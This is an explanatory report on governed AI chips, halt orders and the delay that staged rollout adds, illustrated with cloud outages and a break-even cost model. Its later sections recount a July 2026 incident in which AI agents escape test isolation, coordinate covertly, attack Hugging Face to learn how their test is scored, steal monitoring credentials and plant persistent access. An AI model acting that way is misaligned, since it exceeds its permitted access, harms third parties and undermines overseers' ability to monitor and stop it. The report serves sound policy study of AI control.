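# Emergency halt orders on AI chips and the delay of staged rollout

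## How rules and halt orders would reach an AI chip

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, that work together for weeks. Some proposals for preventing dangerous AI development would put controls in or on the chips themselves. A governed chip is an AI chip that enforces usage rules through a built-in or attached tamper-resistant processor. A halt order is an authorised instruction to stop or restrict computation on some or all governed chips. An order to end a dangerous training run may have to take effect within minutes, but the safe way to change the rules on many machines, staged rollout, is slow. Engineers release a change to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong, because one mistake sent to every machine at once can disable them all.

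Suppose a regulator learns on Monday morning that a company has started a training run on governed chips that a treaty forbids. The regulator has the authority to stop the run, but its update system works in stages and takes two days to reach every chip. If the regulator waits for the stages, the run may continue until Wednesday. If it skips them, every governed chip in the world receives an instruction that nobody has tested on a small group, though most of those chips have nothing to do with the forbidden run.

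Two days can be a small part of a training run or all of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips over 54 days. Two days is less than 4% of that time. But a cluster of about 430,000 such chips, if it worked as efficiently, would do the same amount of computation in two days.

During training, chips repeatedly pass data through a neural network and adjust its numerical weights to produce a model. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the run's state from which it can resume, so a training run is fairly tolerant of interruptions. Meta's 54-day run was interrupted 466 times, more than eight times a day, with many of the interruptions caused by faulty hardware. A halted run loses the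 work done since the last checkpoint and the time the chips stand idle, whereas a halt to inference cuts off users at once. Checkpoints also limit what a halt achieves, since a developer who has one can try to resume the run on chips the order did not reach.

### The flexHEG design

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for the British government research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe how a governed chip might work. They call the design flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. They argue that rival governments might each accept limits on AI development if they could be sure the others were keeping to them, but that inspections would expose secrets and almost no inspector would be trusted by all the major powers. Hardware that all of them had examined could take the inspector's place.

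One of the design's two additions to an AI chip is the guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against the rules and can block it. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising place for it, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data and much of that traffic goes through the card. The guarantee processors would also encrypt the traffic and hand out the keys, so a chip without the keys could not take part in the run.

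The other addition is a secure enclosure around both processors. Its sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh, would detect an attempt to open it and trigger a response that wipes the secret keys. Designers could also have the response permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. No message, forged or mistaken, should be able to destroy a fleet of chips, and a halt order has to go through the guarantee processor, which can later lift the halt. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

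What the guarantee processor enforces is a rule set, a signed policy in the form of software. Take a rule that no training run may use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Enforcing it is harder than it sounds, because each chip in a large run, looked at alone, is only multiplying matrices. Petrie and Aarne's solution works as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own chip performs and enters the count in a log.
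2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the whole log goes with it.
3. The receiving processor adds to its own log any chips that were missing from it. Where a chip appears in both logs, the higher count stands.
4. The sum of the log is then the most computation that can have contributed to the data on that chip. If it passes the limit, the processor blocks further work.

The log has to list each chip's work separately. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would come to 5,000 instead of 3,000 because it would count the first chip's operations twice. A log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic of a large run.

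Whoever can sign a new rule set controls the rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only with valid signatures from at least k of n authorised parties. This minimum, the quorum, could be larger for a rewrite of the whole system than for a small change to one setting. In the simplest arrangement described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, the authorised parties are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign.

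### The path of an ordinary update

For example, five governments might hold signing keys, with three signatures needed to approve an update, and agree to halve the training limit of 10^26 operations. Their engineers would first write the new limit into the guarantee processor's firmware (its low-level software) and give the file a higher version number than the last one. Because the design is open source, each government's own experts could read the code before anybody signs it.

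Next, a standard mathematical function (a hash) reduces the file to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each government signs the fingerprint with a private key that it keeps secret. The matching public keys are already on every chip.

The governments then publish the file with its signatures, and data-centre operators download and install it. The signatures protect the file however it is delivered, so an operator who keeps chips off the internet for security can carry the update in by hand.

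The guarantee processor on the chip recomputes the fingerprint. It skips any signature from a party that is not on its list, and any second signature from a party it has already counted. It checks the rest against the stored public keys and accepts the file once it has found three valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne would also give it rollback protection, which makes it refuse any version older than the one it has already run. Once the processor accepts the file, it blocks any training run that exceeds the new, lower limit.

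An operator who dislikes the new limit can refuse to install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would make each chip depend on a licence, a signed permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. Each licence would state the oldest firmware version it covers, so if an operator ignored the update, the next licence would not work. The operator could still put off the update until the current licence expired, which could be up to three months under a three-month licence.

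The signatures show who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. No step in the sequence checks whether the rule is a good one, so a rule with a misplaced decimal point would still pass. Rollback protection makes such a mistake harder to undo because operators cannot go back to the previous version. The governments have to sign the old rules again under a new version number and send them out by the same route.

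### Three ways to stop a chip

On Monday morning, the regulator could send out a new rule that forbids the run. This is the most flexible method, because the regulator can fit the rule to circumstances nobody foresaw. But it is also the only method that requires every step just described, from drafting to installation, and it puts new code on the chips when there is least time to test it.

The regulator could instead activate a dormant rule, an emergency rule that operators install on the chips in advance and that stays inactive until a trigger or a signed activation message switches it on. Only that short message has to be sent on the day, and engineers can test the rule months earlier. But somebody must have foreseen the emergency well enough to write the rule. Petrie and Aarne's signature scheme already allows something similar on a small scale. The parties could change a number in a settings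 file, within a range fixed beforehand, with fewer signatures than new firmware would need.

A new rule and an activation message both work only if they reach the chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip ultimately controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any signal to stop. A company that is knowingly breaking a treaty has every reason to do so. They conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is to decline to renew a licence. The owner gains nothing by blocking messages in that case, since the chip stops when no renewal arrives. However, this method is slow. If the company's licences have three weeks left to run, the forbidden training run may continue for those three weeks even if the regulator refuses renewal immediately.

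None of these methods can avoid error altogether. They may stop chips that should keep running (a false halt) or fail to stop chips that should halt (a missed halt). A badly written rule can cause either error, as can a rule that relies on outward signs of forbidden work, such as power use or the pattern of traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne expect such classifiers to make both mistakes, in proportions that depend on how designers tune them.

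The choice of method also determines what happens when a message doesn't arrive. A chip that runs until it receives a stop signal will keep running, which is a missed halt if the order was justified. If the chip instead needs a licence to keep running, it will shut down, which is a false halt if its owner has done nothing wrong. Licensing therefore prevents operators from avoiding a halt by blocking messages, but it exposes every honest operator to failures in the licensing system.

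### What exists at the end of 2026

FlexHEG remains a design proposal. When Petrie and Aarne published their technical report in April 2025, they hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centres then being planned, but their own estimates suggested that date would be hard to meet. They thought a version made from add-on parts or new firmware might take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They estimated that new chips with built-in guarantee processors would take roughly four to eight years, from the day a manufacturer began work, to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

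A quicker route would be to change the firmware on chips already in use so that they need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. Petrie and Aarne said this may be possible. It would probably need a lot of help from chip designers, because many components accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. It would also be less secure than a purpose-built enclosure, since an attacker with physical access can sometimes disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature and make it accept fake firmware.

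The US legislation closest to these ideas is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are, not whether they run. The Act would require the Commerce Department to make sure that exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' location or keep a monitored inventory of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence authorisation bill. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the measures were not yet law.

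The wording of the Chip Security Act may still change. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year after enactment to require exported chips to carry, or be subject to, a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them illegally. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so the government could comply without requiring any new function on the chip. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced on 30 November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which, according to Faisal, can track processors for US government audits.

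Tracking a chip does not by itself allow anyone to halt it, but a tracking system can be extended to do so. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that estimate roughly where they are by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a trusted server and return. The chips enter a restricted mode if they cannot confirm that they are in a permitted place. If each chip also identified itself to the server, whoever ran the server could shut down a particular chip by not responding, much as a regulator could by withholding a licence. The committee's version of the Act requires only a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted.

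## What staged rollout prevents and how much time it costs

Valid signatures don't prove that a rule set works. No test environment fully matches a real fleet, so companies with very large networks assume that any change may contain a mistake their tests missed. Microsoft plans every release of Azure, its cloud-computing service, on this assumption. It treats a changed setting as seriously as changed code, because a new setting can trigger an old, unnoticed fault. Staged rollout limits how many machines have the mistake when it is found.

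### From the canary group to the whole fleet

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described its release process to the US standards agency NIST (AWS 2021). After tests on separate machines, the release system installs the change on a canary group, a small group of machines that receives it first. The group may be a single machine and typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area.

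The observation period comes next and gives faults time to appear. AWS waits at least an hour after the canary stage. It can also require a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests of a certain type, to ensure that the new code has run.

During the wait, automatic health checks compare measurements such as error rates, response times and processor load with fixed limits. AWS measures the canaries separately, since a fault on one machine may hardly change the figures for a whole region. The internet company Cloudflare uses similar checks. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a 0.1% limit on the share of requests that end in a server error, measured over ten minutes. Cloudflare's engineers also run the checks on data from past incidents to see how quickly the checks would have reacted.

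If a check fails, the release system automatically reinstalls the previous version. At AWS this rollback has often started by the time the on-call engineer responds. If the checks pass, the release widens. In the typical AWS sequence, the change goes first to a region with little traffic and then to a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. After that it goes to three regions, then up to twelve, then the rest. AWS waits at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group. The whole process takes four or five business days. Updating one region at a time would be safer but could take weeks.

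Microsoft has released changes at three speeds for Azure Front Door, a service that directs internet traffic to its customers' applications. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that new software takes two to three weeks to reach every site. Daily updates to security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, go through several stages with a wait of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings used to reach the whole network in five to ten minutes, because customers expect that speed across the industry. Those settings were an exception to Microsoft's own *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, which advises measuring waits in hours and days rather than minutes.

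Two of these steps would need changes on governed chips. A halt order is meant to stop chips, so a health check that counts every stopped chip as a fault would trigger the rollback of a correct order. Engineers would have to specify which canaries should stop and which should keep running. Rollback protection also makes rollback harder. To make rollback automatic, the authorised parties would have to re-sign the old rules as a new version before the rollout began. Even then, it would work only if the faulty chips could still accept an update, which many Windows computers could not after CrowdStrike's faulty security update in July 2024.

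### A 41-hour schedule

Suppose there are a million governed chips, and a new rule reaches them in five stages:

| Share of fleet with the rule | Chips | Hours since the start | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5 | 12 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 17 | 24 hours |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 41 | none |

The last chips get the rule after 41 hours. If engineers catch a fault during the second stage, it has reached 10,000 chips instead of a million.

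How far a fault spreads depends on how long it takes to appear. If it stops chips within minutes of installation, the health checks should catch it while only the canaries have the rule. If it appears after three hours, 1% of the fleet already has the rule. The share is 10% after ten hours and 50% after a full day. A fault that takes two days to appear reaches every chip despite the staging.

Some waits are more valuable than others. The first hour of waiting reduces the reach of a fast-acting fault from a million chips to a thousand. The last wait takes 24 of the 41 hours and at best halves the damage, because half the fleet already has the rule when that wait begins. Without it, the rollout would finish in 17 hours.

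For a halt order, the same schedule determines how long the forbidden run can continue. At least 90% of the fleet receives no order in the first 17 hours. If each stage is a random selection of chips, a forbidden run on 16,000 chips would lose about 16 at the start, 160 by the end of the first hour and 1,600 by the end of the fifth. Each time, the operator could return to the last checkpoint and try to continue on the remaining chips. The regulator could avoid this by putting the run's chips in the first stage, but only if it knew which chips they were.

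### How many canaries are enough

Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of all machines. A machine picked at random escapes the fault with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such machines all escape it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that at least one canary reveals the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the fault affects 0.1% of machines, 1,000 canaries have a 63% chance of revealing it. The chance rises to 95% with about 3,000 canaries and 99.3% with 5,000.

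Rarer faults are much harder to find. If a fault affects one chip in 100,000, a test on 1,000 canaries has only a 1% chance of finding it, and the third stage, with 100,000 chips, has a 63% chance. But such a fault would stop only about ten chips in a million, so missing it does little harm.

The formula assumes that the canaries are a random sample of the fleet. Suppose a fault occurs only on one model of chip, which makes up 5% of the fleet. If none of the canaries is of that model, the canary stage will miss the fault however many canaries there are. Partly for this reason, Microsoft follows its canary stage with a pilot phase, which is still fairly small but includes more varied hardware, such as different generations of processors.

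Random sampling is awkward for AI chips because they work in clusters. A thousand canaries in one cluster probably share a chip model, an operator and a workload, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would. Spreading them over many clusters would solve that problem, but it would put old and new rule sets in the same training run, where the guarantee processors have to exchange logs. AWS tests for this kind of problem before it releases a change to customers, by running old and new versions together in a test environment to check whether one can read the other's data.

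The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the fault when it occurs. With 1,000 canaries and a fault that affects 0.1% of chips, only one canary would fail on average. Chips also fail for other reasons. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run, 1,000 chips would have about one interruption every two days even without an update. A single canary stopping would therefore be suspicious in the first hour but would mean little over a whole day. If five of 5,000 canaries stopped in the same hour, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

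### Faults that take time to appear

Adding canaries doesn't help catch a fault that takes longer to appear than the observation period lasts. If every canary has a fault that shows only after six hours, a one-hour wait will miss it whether there are 1,000 canaries or 50,000.

Other faults depend on load. Azure's waits are long enough to cover different kinds of use, which may come from office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. On a governed chip, an error in the rule that limits training computation might appear only when the total in the log becomes very large, weeks into a run. A canary that had just started a small job would pass every check. Engineers could test for this error by giving some canaries a log with an artificially high count, but only if they had anticipated it.

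Azure Front Door had a delayed fault of this kind on 29 October 2025. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a sequence of customer changes, handled by two different versions of Microsoft's software, had produced faulty configuration data. The servers loaded the data and reported that they were healthy, so the data passed the check at every stage. They crashed only later, when a background task cleared the old settings from memory. By then the data had reached the whole network and had been saved as the "last known good" version, which automatic rollback would have restored.

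The crashed servers took about four and a half hours to recover. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*, attribute this to a second defect, which discarded each server's stored copy of its customers' settings. The servers had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers before carrying traffic again.

Microsoft lengthened the waits after this outage. It also changed the software to make servers finish all their processing before reporting success, so faulty data of this kind should now show up within ten seconds at each stage. Engineers don't have to wait for a delayed fault if they can make it appear early.

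### Two outages from changes that skipped the stages

Cloudflare carries traffic for many of the world's websites through data centres in hundreds of cities. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or an automated program sent each request. The model relies on a "feature file" that lists the traits it uses. In November 2025, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it straight to every machine on its network because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

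*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces the failure to 11:05 UTC that day, when engineers changed the database's access permissions. The change let the query see a second set of tables that it wasn't written to ignore, so it began to list features more than once. The file, which normally contained about 60 features, now exceeded the 200 that the software on Cloudflare's machines had reserved memory for. The software could not handle a longer file, so it crashed, and people trying to visit Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

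Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero. That score marked real visitors as bots, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned them away. The bad file caused two different faults, and a canary group with only one version of the software would have revealed only one of them.

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. This did nothing to contain the damage, because any part that had the change could produce a bad file for the whole network. It also made the cause harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time.

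Prince's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, although he elsewhere dates the start of the outage to 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37, and they stopped sending new versions of it at 14:24. By 14:30 they had sent an older, good file to every machine, and most traffic recovered. The last services returned to normal at 17:06. The main failure lasted about three hours by this timeline, though Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, puts it at about two hours and ten minutes.

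Cloudflare's engineers therefore spent most of the outage on diagnosis. Automatic rollback can save that time, since a release system can withdraw the latest change before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The engineers also struggled to reach the tools they needed, because the company's security systems blocked them and some internal systems had gone down with the network.

Google Cloud had a similar outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. The outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. Google had added a feature to it on 29 May and released the code region by region. The staged rollout did not reveal the fault, because the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the rollout.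 On 12 June, a policy change of that kind was made with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had used a built-in off switch to disable the feature everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on, because Google had not programmed them to retry after random, increasingly long pauses. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products took longer, and CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives the official duration of the incident as 10:51 a.m. to 6:18 p.m. Pacific time.

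### How Cloudflare slowed its own updates

Cloudflare and Google both released code in stages, but not the data that the code relied on, which went everywhere at once. Before the outage, Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees, then to customers on free plans, and then to everyone else, but a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds. After a second, shorter outage on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare put fixing this gap ahead of all other work.

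In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished. The central new component, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the network and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could already arrange this themselves, but it took a lot of effort and few did it consistently. Snapstone makes it the default. Cloudflare expects that the system would now catch the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

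Cloudflare also changed how its servers handle a file they cannot read. They now keep using the old file or, if there isn't one, let traffic through without the bot check. This makes sense for a company whose main duty is to keep websites online. If governed chips did the same, a garbled halt order would no longer shut down the whole fleet by accident, but the chips it was meant to stop would keep running under their old rules.

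Snapstone slows down configuration changes. Cloudflare says most internal changes no longer reach its network instantly, but it has not published how long each stage lasts. If the health checks rely on error rates measured over ten minutes, as in the example from Brahmbhatt and colleagues, a rollout with several stages probably takes tens of minutes, rather than the seconds it took before.

Microsoft reports that after it made a similar change following the October outage, the time for a customer's settings to reach all of Azure Front Door rose from between five and ten minutes to about 45. By March 2026, Microsoft had reduced it to about 20 minutes and planned to reach 15 by the end of April. Food Taster, a separate process on every server, helped make this possible. It handles no customer traffic and loads each new configuration before the live software does. When engineers deliberately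 sent out a faulty configuration in January 2026, Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. A guarantee processor could test a new rule set in the same way, but this would catch only faults that appear when the rule set is loaded.

The delay that matters for a halt order is the time until the last relevant chip receives it, which can be long even when updates are frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of its system for running customers' programs in one week of 2026, but it sends each release out in waves and often starts a new one before the last has finished. AWS releases changes several times a day, though each takes four or five business days to reach every region.

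The Azure figures suggest that a regulator might get a partly tested settings change to a whole fleet in 15 or 20 minutes, if the chips already had the code to carry it out. New code for the same service takes two to three weeks to roll out. Microsoft owns the servers it updates, whereas governed chips would belong to many companies, some of which would keep them offline.

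## When a faster halt is worth the risk of a faulty one

An order that reaches every chip in 20 minutes instead of 41 hours saves less than two days. Whether the time saved matters depends on how long the earlier steps take. Somebody must notice the danger, find out which chips are responsible and get permission to halt them. If those steps take a month, faster delivery changes little, and it still exposes the whole fleet to an untested instruction.

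### The five steps of a halt

The time to a halt has five parts:

1. Detection lasts from the start of the dangerous activity until somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribution is the time it takes to trace the activity to particular chips and to whoever controls them.
3. Authorisation covers the decision to halt, including the time to collect a quorum of signatures.
4. Delivery lasts until the order has reached the chips, and includes any staged rollout.
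5. Enforcement lasts until the activity has stopped and has not simply moved elsewhere.

Staged rollout lengthens only the delivery of a halt order, and sometimes it need not lengthen the total time to a halt. If officials take two days to decide, engineers can spend those days testing the order on chips volunteered by their owners.

The appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) begins with attribution. Before anyone can switch off a rogue AI system, they have to find the hardware it runs on, for example by tracing its internet address. Barnett et al. consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the system has reached only a few data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy may be impossible. A halt order would not help much there either, because ordinary computers have no guarantee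 processor. For that case, Barnett et al. suggest only research into drastic measures such as cutting power to parts of the electrical grid.

Authorisation may involve several senior officials. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order the shutdown of an AI system capable of "catastrophic harm".

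### How long the steps took in July 2026

The bill was a response to an incident at OpenAI that gives real times for most of these steps. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they broke out through an internal server that supplied their software packages.

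The agents also used that server as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents took part. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The main events, most of them from the technical report that OpenAI published, were:

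| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
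| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another model from that family and shuts it down |

There were 281.5 hours between the agents' first contact with the internet and the first stopped run. Detection took 276 of those hours (98%), so an instant halt order could have saved only part of the remaining 5.5 hours.

Agents still did harm in those last hours. After the alert, they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They took full control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. They finished one of their test tasks at 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI began to stop the runs.

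OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, its monitoring detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. OpenAI found that someone had taken over the server, rebuilt it and paused some evaluations, then restarted them on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again within a day. A faster halt would not have helped on either occasion, because nobody with the power to stop the runs thought it necessary to keep them stopped.

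Attribution was harder for the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by AI agents but says the company did not know which model the agents used. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so they switched to a model they could run themselves.

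The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. A regulator with an instant halt order ready on 16 July would not have known which chips to send it to. Hugging Face could end the attack on its own systems a week before anyone identified the attacker, because it could close its servers to an intruder without knowing the intruder's identity.

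Both companies have since worked on the early steps. OpenAI now has a system that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work. It estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, almost nine days earlier than the real alert. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly. At Hugging Face, where the attackers had spread through the network over a weekend, a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

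### Three emergencies compared

The benefit of fast delivery depends on the kind of emergency. The table compares the 41-hour rollout with a 20-minute one. The third row uses the July 2026 times for everything except delivery, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Emergency | Detection (hours) | Attribution and authorisation (hours) | Total with 41-hour delivery | Total with 20-minute delivery | Time saved |
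|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run near a forbidden level | 0 | 24 | 65 | 24 | 63% |
| Treaty breach | 1,080 | 240 | 1,361 | 1,320 | 3% |
| Attack by AI agents, as in July 2026 | 276 | 6 | 323 | 282 | 13% |
| The same attack, detected in one hour | 1 | 6 | 48 | 7 | 85% |

If a training run is limited to a fixed amount of computation, the guarantee processors enforce the limit automatically and nobody needs to send an order. The emergency arises when the limit turns out to be too high. For example, evaluators might test a checkpoint late in a run and find a dangerous ability they had not expected until much later. They already know who the developer is, so most of the delay comes from deciding to halt the run and from the staged rollout of the order.

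If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, a three-day delay permits another 3% of the planned computation, and a ten-minute delay permits 0.007%. That 3% can matter because a model's abilities may not grow in proportion to the computation spent on it. If the dangerous ability appears at 98% and the authorities decide to halt at 97%, a ten-minute rollout stops the run before that point, while a three-day rollout gives the developer just enough time to finish the model.

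OpenAI has some evidence that a model's behaviour can change as training goes on. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack and found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during the run, while serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. This is a reason not to treat every day of training as equally harmless, though it doesn't show that the last 3% is special.

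Stopping the chips on day 97 leaves the developer's checkpoints intact, and the developer may still use a copy from day 96 to answer requests or resume training elsewhere. Once a checkpoint above the forbidden level exists, a faster halt is too late to prevent it, and somebody has to find the copies and lock or delete them. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It still found one in use six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down, even though it was searching its own systems and wanted to find every copy.

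Barnett and colleagues list several ways to discover a treaty breach, including inspections, whistleblowers, espionage and monitoring of the chips themselves. They consider the first three technically ready, but say that monitoring built into the hardware has no working prototypes yet. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a breach begins at a random time between visits, they will discover it after 45 days on average, even if they never overlook anything. Governments may then argue for days over the evidence. If discovery and debate take eight weeks in total, the 41 hours of staging add little to the delay.

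The hours lost to a staged rollout matter more once the company knows a halt is coming. Staging gives the company that warning, because a large run will probably lose a few chips in the first stage. The company then has a day and a half to copy its checkpoints and move the work. The authorities could avoid warning the company by testing the order on other companies' chips and then sending it to all of the suspect company's chips at once.

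**AI agents attacking other systems.** The agents in July took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access on several of its clusters. They found a valuable private key within the first three and a half hours. Detection in July was so slow that even an instant order would have come a week too late to protect Hugging Face. If detection took an hour, an order delivered in 20 minutes would stop the agents after about seven hours, when they had done only part of the damage, while an order delivered in 41 hours would let them finish. Fast delivery therefore helps an authority most if it already detects attacks quickly.

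Halting the chips would stop the agents' models but would not undo what the agents had set up elsewhere. In July, the agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and could have kept running after the models stopped. On OpenAI's own systems, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

### The break-even delay

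Suppose an authority has reached the delivery step. It has a halt order ready and can either push it to every chip at once or stage it, which adds *T* hours. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the push is faulty.
- *C* is the cost of a faulty push that reaches the whole fleet.
- *r* is the share of that cost that remains if the authority stages the push.
- *q* is the chance that the threat is real.
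- *H* is the harm that a real threat does in each hour of delay.

If the authority pushes the order at once, it can expect to lose *pC* to faults. If it stages the order, it can expect to lose only *prC* to faults, but it also loses *qHT* to the delay. Staging is cheaper as long as

*prC* + *qHT* < *pC*.

The two sides are equal when the delay is

*T\** = *pC*(1 − *r*) / (*qH*).

*T\** is the damage that staging is expected to prevent, in dollars, divided by the expected cost of waiting, in dollars per hour. Staging for longer than *T\** costs more than it saves.

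As an illustration, take a fleet of a million chips that rent for $2 an hour. A faulty push that stops them all for 24 hours costs $48 million. Suppose that 1% of pushes are faulty and that staging leaves a tenth of the damage, so *r* is 0.1. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the threat is real and that a real threat does $1 million of harm an hour, which makes *qH* $100,000 an hour. Then

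*T\** = 0.01 × $48,000,000 × 0.9 / $100,000 = 4.3 hours.

In this example, the authority should accept a four-hour rollout but not a 41-hour one. The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Chance of a faulty push | *qH* = $10,000 an hour | *qH* = $100,000 an hour | *qH* = $1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 1% | 43 hours | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes |
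| 10% | 18 days | 43 hours | 4.3 hours |

The cost of a faulty push matters just as much. If engineers had to repair the chips by hand and the fleet stayed down for a week, *C* would be $336 million and the break-even delay would rise to 30 hours. The break-even delay would also rise if the outage cut off services worth more than the rent of the chips. If the order went to only a small group of chips, *C* and the break-even delay would both shrink.

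*T\** is the longest delay worth accepting for a given *r*, but the best delay may be shorter. A longer wait usually lowers *r*, so the authority should compare the losses each additional wait would prevent with the cost of the delay. Suppose that 60% of serious faults appear in the first hour and another 20% in the next four. With the figures above, the expected loss from faults is $480,000 for each immediate push (1% of $48 million). Waiting an hour after the canary stage prevents up to 60% of that loss, or $288,000, and costs $100,000 in delay. Waiting another four hours prevents at most another $96,000 and costs $400,000. The authority should therefore watch the canaries for an hour and then send the order to everyone else.

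### The same choice with security patches

System administrators have long faced a similar choice. If they install a security patch at once, it may break their systems. If they wait, attackers may use the flaw it was meant to fix. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled this decision. Their rule is to install the patch at the first moment when

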